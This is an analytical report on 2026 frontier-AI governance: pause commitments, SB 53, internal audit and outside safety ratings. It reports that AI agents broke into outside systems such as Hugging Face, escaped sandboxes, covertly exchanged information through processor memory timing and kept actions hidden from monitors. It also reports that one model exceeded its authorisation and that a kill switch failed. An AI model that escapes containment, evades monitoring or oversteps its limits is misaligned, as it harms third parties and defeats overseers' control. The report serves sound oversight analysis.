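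Within Anthropic, however, the wrong setting removed almost the only safeguard left, because the company had switched off its filters and had no adequate live monitoring of these tests. This was therefore not a common-cause failure in the strict sense, which disables safeguards that are in place. Irregular made the error or shared in it, but Anthropic had decided how much would depend on the setting being right.

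Under Anthropic's new rules, outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must by default isolate the tests, verify the isolation before every evaluation and monitor the runs live. They should also confirm that each task is solvable. Anthropic built a classifier for its own tests that blocks a model's action when the model unexpectedly gets internet access.

Irregular disabled the affected test, says it will recheck invented names before each run, and is expanding its manual review. OpenAI promised to review how it handles outside testing. Adkins is quoted on Gemini's behaviour but not on any change in how Google runs its tests.

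Anthropic also tested its new monitors on the old cases. The monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But the monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness afterwards, partly by reading a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because, based on that reasoning, they treated the systems as simulated. A monitor that checks only whether data is leaving the test can't fail in this way, because it doesn't use the model's reasoning.

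## Promises to pause that were kept, changed or disputed

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Pausing is the last resort in risk management, used when a company can't reduce a risk to an acceptable level in any other way. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause in such cases but withdrew the promise in February 2026, so a written promise can't explain its pause. A written promise only partly explains OpenAI's decisions.

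### What Anthropic promised before

Under a promise to pause, a company whose model crosses a capability threshold must stop training or releasing more powerful models until its safeguards are ready. Because a pause is expensive, the promise gives the company a strong reason to build the safeguards early. Anthropic (2026) credits its old policy with this effect, since the company developed better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons to meet its own standard.

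Anthropic wrote in its original policy that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the 2024 version as keeping the company's "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The company also acknowledges that it had made this commitment regardless of what other developers did.

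Under its old promise, Anthropic had described the safeguards for its second and third safety levels in detail but left the fourth and higher levels largely undefined. In March 2025 it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. Without a definition of adequate safeguards for the fourth level and above, nobody could have determined whether Anthropic was keeping its promise at those levels.

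### What it promises now

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, which should stop leading state-backed groups, for models that could help experts create new biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep its own protections at least as strong as they already are, but those were not meant to stop states that specifically targeted the company.

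Anthropic still promises to delay a model in some situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
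| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three, but Anthropic's table does not include it. "Highly capable" means a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Neither promise to delay applies below that level.

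Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If the evidence about competitors is unclear, it may continue. In May 2025, by contrast, it responded to uncertainty by strengthening its biological safeguards, because it could no longer rule out the danger.

In return, Anthropic promises to disclose more. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report. If the case for continuing depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must approve it too. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible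 Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### The case for giving up the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that the public cares about the total risk from all AI companies. It says that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

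An example with invented numbers shows when this is true. Suppose a careful company has 40% of all users and a careless one has the other 60%. For each tenth of the market, the careful company's product does 1 unit of harm and the careless company's does 3, so the total harm is 4 + 18 = 22. Now suppose the careful company withdraws its product.

| Share of its users who switch to the careless company | Total harm |
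| --- | --- |
| None | 18 |
| A quarter | 21 |
| A third | 22 |
| All | 30 |

Withdrawing the product increases the harm if more than a third of its users switch to the rival. But withdrawing can increase the harm only if the rival is less careful, and a company is a poor judge of that. If every company believes it is more careful than the others, each has a reason to continue and none will stop.

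Anthropic had other reasons. It had expected thresholds to give clear signals, but for biological weapons its models entered a "zone of ambiguity" where tests could not show that the risk was either low or high. It had hoped that evidence of danger would persuade governments to act, but American politics moved towards competitiveness and growth. It also thought that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, citing RAND's judgement about SL5.

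Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause in name only, by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected this because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it openly changed the policy's text before it reached those levels, which was more candid than its late change to the security standard in May 2025.

### What the critics answer

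One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the change to Anthropic's policy "massive". The participant argues that Anthropic had clearly presented the old policy as unconditional, and could have written that it would stop only if others made equivalent promises if it had meant that. According to the essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and some now consider such promises by any AI company worthless.

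The critics have a strong argument about competition. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But Anthropic could foresee in 2023 that it would have rivals, and a promise to stop matters mostly when stopping would help a competitor, because otherwise a company has little reason to break it.

Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a living document. That entitled Anthropic to change it, but it also means outsiders should have relied on the old promise less than its wording suggested. The new version is probably a more accurate guide to what Anthropic will do, which is useful to regulators, but it protects the public less.

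### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI had already written an exception for competition into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to "still keep safeguards at a level more protective", but did not specify the comparison, which is presumably with the competitor's safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism at the time.

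Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped only 61% and still be more protective than the rival. Out of every hundred dangerous requests, 39 would then get through instead of 5, nearly eight times as many. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI would apply that condition itself and could argue that the extra risk was small because attackers could already use the rival's model.

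Still, OpenAI can invoke the clause only after a rival has released such a system, and it must tell the public. Anthropic's new policy allows it to continue without meeting either condition, but if it relies on its competitors to justify the decision, it must discuss them in the risk report.

Other parts of the framework are loose too. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI generally doesn't specify how certain it must be that its safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". But the commentary also calls the new structure more sensible than the old one.

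### Promises that California can enforce

Since the start of 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow their published frameworks, but the law doesn't prescribe what risk is acceptable. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, says in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company that breaks its own rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

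In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI had promised in its May Frontier Governance Framework to assess each new model for risks from cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a risk tier from one to three in each category. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

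OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the new document explains how its practices align with specific regulations. It had published test results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework.

The missing tier probably made little difference for cyberattacks, because OpenAI had announced in *Path to Astra*, two days before the release, that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. It matters more for loss of control, because the older framework contains no assessment of that risk, according to the Midas Project. Readers of OpenAI's reports on these models therefore couldn't find out how the company rated that risk, even after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough.

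No court is publicly known to have ruled on the accusation. California's November 2026 lawsuit rests on laws other than SB 53, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and IBTimes UK mentions no SB 53 claim. But Broadband Breakfast reports that the attorney general calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, so a state may be able to act on a broken promise without using SB 53. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, compared with the $2,500 per violation that California is seeking from each defendant.

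A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less or write more vaguely. Both companies also keep a separate document for legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it and the older framework together describe the company's practices. It is unclear how far the law covers promises that appear only in the older framework.

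### What OpenAI stopped

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI repeatedly stopped or delayed work:

| When | What it stopped | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right after the July breach | Use of its leading models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The breach |
| Announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | The breach, and signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity |
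| 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet |
| Reported on 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests |

The August pause was partial. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), smaller training runs continued while the company checked its safeguards, and the largest run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". In a statement quoted by DIGIT, it presented the slowdown as consistent with its earlier promises, saying "we always said we would take action".

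OpenAI prepared much more thoroughly for the October restart than for the one on 7 July. This time it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that in one experiment, agents in separate environments exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. Before it resumed training, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found.

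But OpenAI itself decided that the repairs were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

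The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to what a framework is meant to achieve, because OpenAI held back the model after tests and before it caused any known harm. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Reuters, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation. OpenAI wrote on 18 November that it had held the model back to meet its standards. Outsiders still don't know how often the model exceeded its limits or what result would have allowed its release.

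### The framework or the incident

OpenAI's framework explains some of these decisions. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might be Critical, a level at which its rules require safeguards during development. It then extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept a significant number of tasks on hold until they met the new security standard. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

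The framework doesn't explain the earlier stop in July, which came before the finding about Astra. The same framework was in force on 27 June, when on-call staff advised against stopping a run, and on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its tests. OpenAI stopped after the breach that followed. In August the company conceded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

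Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic considered its safeguards good enough to prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) had reported that Anthropic had also paused some of its work after its own incidents and had resumed most of it under new safeguards. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause six months earlier.

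An incident can change a company's decisions both by bringing public pressure and by showing managers that a danger is real. The September pause suggests that recognition of the danger played at least some part. By OpenAI's dates, the pause began on the day its model reached the internet, which left little time for public anger about that incident. But OpenAI was under scrutiny over the July breach and knew that a second one would be much harder to explain.

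It is harder to tell why OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Testers found a problem and managers acted on it, as the company had promised after the GPT-4o update. But the test results arrived during the worst publicity OpenAI had faced over its agents, so it is unclear whether the same results would have stopped a release a year earlier. Holding back a profitable model in a year without such publicity, under a rule published beforehand, would be better evidence that the company keeps its promises.

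### Who may move the limit

If a company writes its own threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it and can change it at any time, the threshold doesn't strictly bind the company. It can still influence what the company does. Anthropic built better filters because of its old policy, and changing that policy damaged its reputation. But Anthropic was willing to accept that damage, and a company with more money at stake might accept more.

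A rule that nobody could change would also cause problems. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval made teams run frequent tests instead of improving them. It also stopped requiring stronger safeguards for models with an early form of autonomy, which it no longer thought dangerous enough to need them. These changes loosened the policy, but they were plausible responses to experience.

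When a company changes a safety rule, it matters whether it has learned that the rule was wrong or has found it too hard to keep. Anthropic recognises this in version 3.0 of its policy, where it commits to avoid lowering its safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The policy itself does poorly by this standard. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it expected some of the safeguards to be out of reach, and it had learned nothing to suggest that they were unnecessary.

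Companies could revise their rules as they learn and still limit the temptation to adjust a rule for a model they want to release. For example, they could apply stricter rules immediately but wait six months before applying looser ones. That wait would have prevented Anthropic from narrowing its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a change by the day the change takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. The board must approve the change after consulting the trust.

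A waiting period would leave open who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic itself believes outside bodies should ultimately judge whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. It already promises to commission a review of whether it followed its main procedures about once a year, but this review doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were right.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed thresholds that would apply to all leading developers. Each company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing the next threshold, so that careful companies would not lose business to careless ones. OpenAI cited its September pause as an example of accepting such a loss. The proposal would answer Anthropic's main objection to stopping alone if the other companies agreed and somebody enforced the thresholds. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well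 a model predicts text, as a rough measure of a model's intelligence. It acknowledged that perplexity doesn't guarantee that people can control the model, and proposed that developers also show they can monitor its behaviour well enough.

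## How a company can find out that a practice does not work

OpenAI did not notice that its release process had no test for sycophancy until users complained, and Anthropic searched its hacking tests for real break-ins only after OpenAI had announced one. To find such faults before they do harm, a company has to give somebody the job of looking for them. At banks, airlines and most other listed companies, an internal audit team does this job by checking how the organisation manages its risks. The team reports to the board of directors, and the managers whose work it checks have no power over it.

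### The three lines of defence

Internal audit is one part of a common division of duties known as the three lines of defence:

| Line | Who belongs to it at an AI company | What they do about a risky model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Research and product teams | Build the model, test it and add safeguards |
| Second | Risk, legal and compliance staff | Advise those teams and challenge their conclusions |
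| Third | Internal audit | Check whether both groups do this well, and tell the board |

The board needs its own source of information because most directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. A head of research, for example, may play down the risks of a release that would help their career. The chief risk officer can give the board estimates of the risks, and the head of internal audit can tell it how far to trust them.

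Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, argues that without an internal audit team, at least some faults will go unnoticed. He suggests that auditors recalculate risk estimates themselves, work out how someone could get around a safeguard, or ask an engineer to break a rule and see whether anyone notices. He would start with a head of audit and two full-time staff.

He also thinks auditors could hear from employees who don't trust their managers. The OpenAI employees who warned about missing monitoring wrote to executives, who replied that the tests had to go ahead. An internal auditor could have taken the same complaint to the board.

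Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow things down and might have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months, on top of the six months OpenAI had already spent on safety work. He replies that a rushed release can cost a company more than a delay. For example, Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Auditors also cost money, but he points out that one or two employees could do some of the work part-time. That option loses much of the benefit, though, because part-time auditors still have to please their managers.

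Some companies may believe they already have people who do this, but he wrote in his earlier article on the three lines that, as far as he knew, none of these people had it as their main responsibility or were independent of management.

Schuett concedes that everything depends on whether the auditors are able and willing to find faults. He is less worried that an audit team would make people feel too safe, because he thinks nobody sees internal audit as a complete solution. That reason seems unconvincing, since OpenAI and Anthropic both relied too heavily on isolated test networks, which probably nobody there would have called a complete solution.

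### Which AI companies have internal auditors

In 2023, Schuett found from company filings that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA seemed to have internal audit teams. He thought these teams at big technology companies often neglected the harm AI could do to society. He found no public sign of a team at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, had one. In a survey of 51 experts, 86% agreed that companies like these should have an internal audit team.

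Later evidence is indirect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave seven of twelve companies 0% for the involvement of internal audit and found that only one, Anthropic, documents a position similar to a chief risk officer. But the paper graded frameworks, and a company can have auditors without mentioning them in its framework. So it is still unclear which AI companies have an internal audit team that examines risks from AI.

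### What auditors would examine

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. In a model audit, the auditor might check whether a filter blocks what it should; in a system audit, whether alerts reach someone who can act on them; and in a governance audit, who may approve a release and on what information.

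Findings about models go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new ways around safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and their results stay valid longer, but they can miss technical failures. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had a risk register and incident procedures, but it did not fix known software flaws, and intruders used them.

An audit of OpenAI's filters in early 2026 would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had switched them off for the test. An auditor who asked on-call staff when they may stop a run and who decides whether to restart it would have had a better chance of finding the weakness.

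The conclusions auditors can draw depend on what the company lets them see. Policies and organisation charts show only what the company intends to do. Written procedures and system documentation let auditors judge whether a safeguard's design is sound, but they need interviews, incident records and often technical logs to find out whether people carry it out. For example, Gomez and colleagues cite audits at Boeing that found staff systematically failing to follow documented procedures.

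Giving auditors wider access creates a security risk, since a list of a company's weak safeguards would be very useful to a thief. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, time limits and records of what auditors look at. OpenAI has allowed limited access of this kind, letting Apollo Research read the written reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models for a fixed period. If auditors can't see enough, they should say so and draw a weaker conclusion.

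Companies in other industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year. AI developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so about three releases would come out between yearly audits. Gomez and colleagues recommend yearly audits as a baseline, automated checks where possible, and quick reviews after incidents, but even a quick review takes six to eight weeks. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after shutting down the compromised service, so a review could have informed that decision only if the company had waited.

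Gomez and colleagues favour a head of audit who works for the company, reports to the board and brings in outside specialists when needed. Employees know the company better, and using them keeps confidential information in-house, but outsiders may suspect them of "marking one's own homework". An outside firm looks more independent but may hope to sell the company other services. Auditors who come from the safety team should not check safeguards they recently helped design.

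### How many trials an auditor needs

Suppose a company says its filter blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests. An auditor draws requests at random, tries them, and wants to be 95% confident that the claim is true. If the filter fails in exactly 1% of cases, the chance that it blocks 299 requests in a row is:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

That chance is just under 5%, and it would be lower for a worse filter. After 299 trials without a failure, the auditor can accept the claim at the 95% confidence level. With 298 trials the chance is slightly above 5%, so 299 is the minimum. To support a claim of 99.9%, the auditor would need 2,995 trials without a failure at the same confidence level.

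A good filter can easily fail this test:

| How often the filter really fails | Chance that it passes 299 trials |
| --- | --- |
| 1 time in 50 | 0.2% |
| 1 time in 100 | 5% |
| 1 time in 200 | 22% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 74% |

A filter that fails 1 time in 200 has half the failure rate the company claims, but it would still fail the test almost four times in five. The auditor could decide in advance to allow one failure, which would require 473 trials for the same confidence. Repeating the test until the filter passes would be a mistake, because even a filter that fails 1 time in 100 has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A manager with a release date to meet may be tempted to keep trying.

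The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. A company learns little more from testing 299 slight variations on a single request than from testing that request once.

Some faults need only one trial. A wrong setting, such as the open connection in Irregular's tests, fails every time.

The calculation doesn't apply to intruders who adapt, because they don't choose requests at random. If 1 wording in 1,000 gets past the filter, the auditor will probably not see it in 299 trials, but an intruder can keep trying until they find it and then use it every time.

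To learn how well the filter resists attackers, the auditor has to hire skilled people to try to get past it and report how long it takes them. If they succeed in two days, the company knows that the filter is weak against determined attackers, whatever percentage it blocks. If they haven't succeeded after a month, someone more skilled still could.

### The London Whale

Banks have long used the three lines of defence, so their experience is a good test of whether the arrangement works. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its London traders had made such large bets that rivals nicknamed one trader the London Whale. The bank's task force and a US Senate subcommittee both published their findings in 2013.

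The traders, who were the first line of defence, increased their bets as the losses grew and valued those bets too favourably, which hid part of the losses.

The risk managers had set limits, but the office exceeded them more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The bank mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits. One limit concerned value at risk, an estimate of the most the office would lose on all but its worst days. After the office exceeded this limit in January, the bank adopted a new model, which cut the estimate from $132 million to $66 million.

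The new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand, and one formula was wrong. It should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 4% to 5%, for example, the results would be:

- correct: 1 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 22%
- in the spreadsheet: 1 ÷ 9 ≈ 11%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so dividing by the sum made every change look half as large as it was and the market seem calmer. The task force concluded that the mistake had probably lowered the estimate of value at risk, though it is unclear by how much. Schuett gives a similar example of human error, in which someone slips a line in a risk register. The bank's model reviewers, part of the second line of defense, had approved the model. An auditor who recalculated the figure from the raw data, as Schuett suggests, would probably have found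 the mistake.

On 30 March 2012, internal audit rated the London office's credit trading as needing improvement, because nobody had reviewed some of its models and its methods for checking prices were inconsistent. But the head of the office had told the traders to stop trading a week earlier, and the bank already held positions it couldn't exit at low cost. The bank's main federal regulator later concluded that internal audit of these trades had been ineffective.

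Critics of the three lines had expected failures like these. Arndorfer and Minto (2015) list traders with the wrong incentives, risk managers who are too close to the traders or lack the skills to challenge them, and auditors whose value depends on their knowledge. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) report another common complaint, that auditors intervene too late. One large loss can't show how well the arrangement usually works, because Senate inquiries don't examine the losses that auditors prevent.

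Studies of internal audit are mildly encouraging. Schuett cites research linking internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, Carcello and colleagues (2020) found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. But perceived risk may fall without the real risk changing, and well-run companies may have both good auditors and little fraud. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines of defense as a whole reduce risk, and none of internal audit at AI companies.

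### Grades from outside

Outsiders can also look for weak practices, but most have to rely on what companies publish. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by two former OpenAI employees, graded five companies on six practices, including containment, monitoring and outside review, according to La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta*. The Future of Life Institute uses a panel of reviewers and also asks companies to fill in a survey. In work done at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues score the text of frameworks against 65 criteria. An earlier SaferAI rating gave 0% if a framework didn't mention a principle and 100% for exemplary implementation, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

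| Rater | Scope | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 9 companies, 37 indicators | Anthropic C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C, Meta D+, xAI F |
| Guidelight, August 2026 | 5 companies, 6 practices | Anthropic and OpenAI C+, Google D+, xAI D-, Meta F |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks, 65 criteria | Anthropic highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, median 18% |

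The raters agree that Anthropic is near the top and that no company does well, but they rank Meta differently. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's ranking, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and came last in Guidelight's a month later. The two rankings don't necessarily contradict each other, because the institute also grades matters such as current harms and information sharing.

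A single rater's scores for the same company can vary a lot by topic. Anthropic shared Guidelight's best overall grade but scored among the lowest for its published plans to contain a model that escapes human control. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026) reports that OpenAI scored highest on those plans, with 3 out of 5, partly because it had repeatedly stopped work after safety incidents. It is reasonable to give a company credit for responding to a real incident, but a company that has had no incidents can't earn that credit.

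The companies object that such grades measure only what companies publish. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it has, and has used, a process for restricting a model's permissions, pausing its work or taking it offline. A Google spokesperson said Guidelight's report did not cover all of the company's safety measures, but did not say whether Google had an unpublished containment plan. Lily Li, a lawyer who advises on AI, sees a legal reason for companies to stay silent. If a company makes very specific promises and breaks them, people can sue it for misleading advertising.

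Assodigitale notes that a company with a low grade may still have internal measures. A high grade doesn't prove that a company's measures work, a limitation that Stelling and colleagues acknowledge in their own study. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* also warns that a strong score for disclosure or governance doesn't show how a model will behave in use.

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether better grades predict fewer failures. The incidents of 2026 don't obviously support the idea, since models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-ranked companies in the institute's index, broke into other organisations' systems. But these companies may run more hacking tests and disclose more of what goes wrong. A fairer test would compare companies' grades in one year with the number of failures that victims or regulators discovered in the next. With only five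 companies, though, any match that wasn't nearly perfect could easily be due to chance.

Ratings are more useful for showing what companies could already do. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. The gap is widest for governance (which includes audit), where the best commitments combined would score 75% and the median is 20%. Companies can copy governance practices from other industries without solving any research problem, so they have less excuse for this gap.

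### Investigators invited by the company

METR and Redwood Research saw far more than the raters when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what its agents did, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. METR called this an "excellent precedent". The investigators' 91-page report appeared on 26 August 2026, about five weeks after OpenAI discovered its part in the breach, so they had at most that long to investigate.

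Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked the independent firms to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period begins on the day OpenAI resumed its tests, so it leaves out the warnings staff had in May and June and the shutdown on 5 July.

OpenAI was the company under investigation, and it decided which week the outsiders would examine. A narrow scope makes sense for a quick investigation of a complicated attack, and OpenAI published its own account of the earlier events. But an internal audit team that reports to the board could have followed the same evidence back to May without asking the managers involved for permission.

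### What the law requires

In December 2026, the law still leaves most of this checking to the companies. California's SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit of whether developers follow their frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for checking their risk management, and the results must reach the board. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code leaves open whether employees or outsiders do the checking. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms such as X to pay for an independent audit every year, but that audit covers the platform's duties, not how xAI trains or tests its models.

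Companies have promised more than the law requires. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord that provides for an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

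Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

An American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would go further by having government agencies define levels of hazard and the safeguards each level requires, and by placing independent examiners inside the companies to check compliance. It cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being built, and federal oversight of large banks.

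Dozens of federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan in 2012, but the bank left the results of its London traders' portfolio out of routine reports to its regulator. The examiners could have asked for the missing figures but were slow to do so. To avoid similar gaps, evaluators inside an AI company would need the right to choose what they examine, including logs and incident records that nobody has offered them, and enough expertise to notice when something is missing.

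### Is culture the root problem?

David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, left after more than three years. In an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, he argued that the company's safety culture is broken. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he objects to OpenAI fixing problems only after they appear, which he says makes failures almost certain. His examples include the Hugging Face breach and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

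Robinson wants AI companies to learn from experts in aviation and nuclear engineering, who build systems so that no single mistake or broken part leads to disaster. He writes that OpenAI and its competitors work with "far less redundancy and rigor", although permanently losing control of AI would be much worse than a nuclear meltdown. He says he should have stayed and fought for a different way of thinking, but the pace inside the company made this nearly impossible.

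Tom's Hardware quotes no reply from OpenAI. OpenAI's recent changes partly support his criticism, because the company extended its monitoring and built a central stop system only after the breach. But it now also requires an approved safety case before starting any research job that uses agents, which is closer to what he is asking for.

Steven Adler, one of Guidelight's founders and another former OpenAI safety researcher, puts more weight on fixed procedures. He told La Nación that safety practices should be part of how a company develops its models and should not depend on the whims of whoever is in charge. A written rule can stay in force after a careless executive leaves, but people still have to follow it when it delays something they care about.

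Culture is hard to test because almost any failure can be blamed on it afterwards. OpenAI's on-call staff may have let the run continue on 27 June because the company valued speed too highly, or because nobody had told them when to stop a run. Now that staff have the 30-minute rule, an internal auditor could set off realistic alerts without warning, some during unimportant runs and some during expensive ones shortly before a release. If staff paused the unimportant runs on time but let the expensive ones continue, that would be good evidence for Robinson's view.
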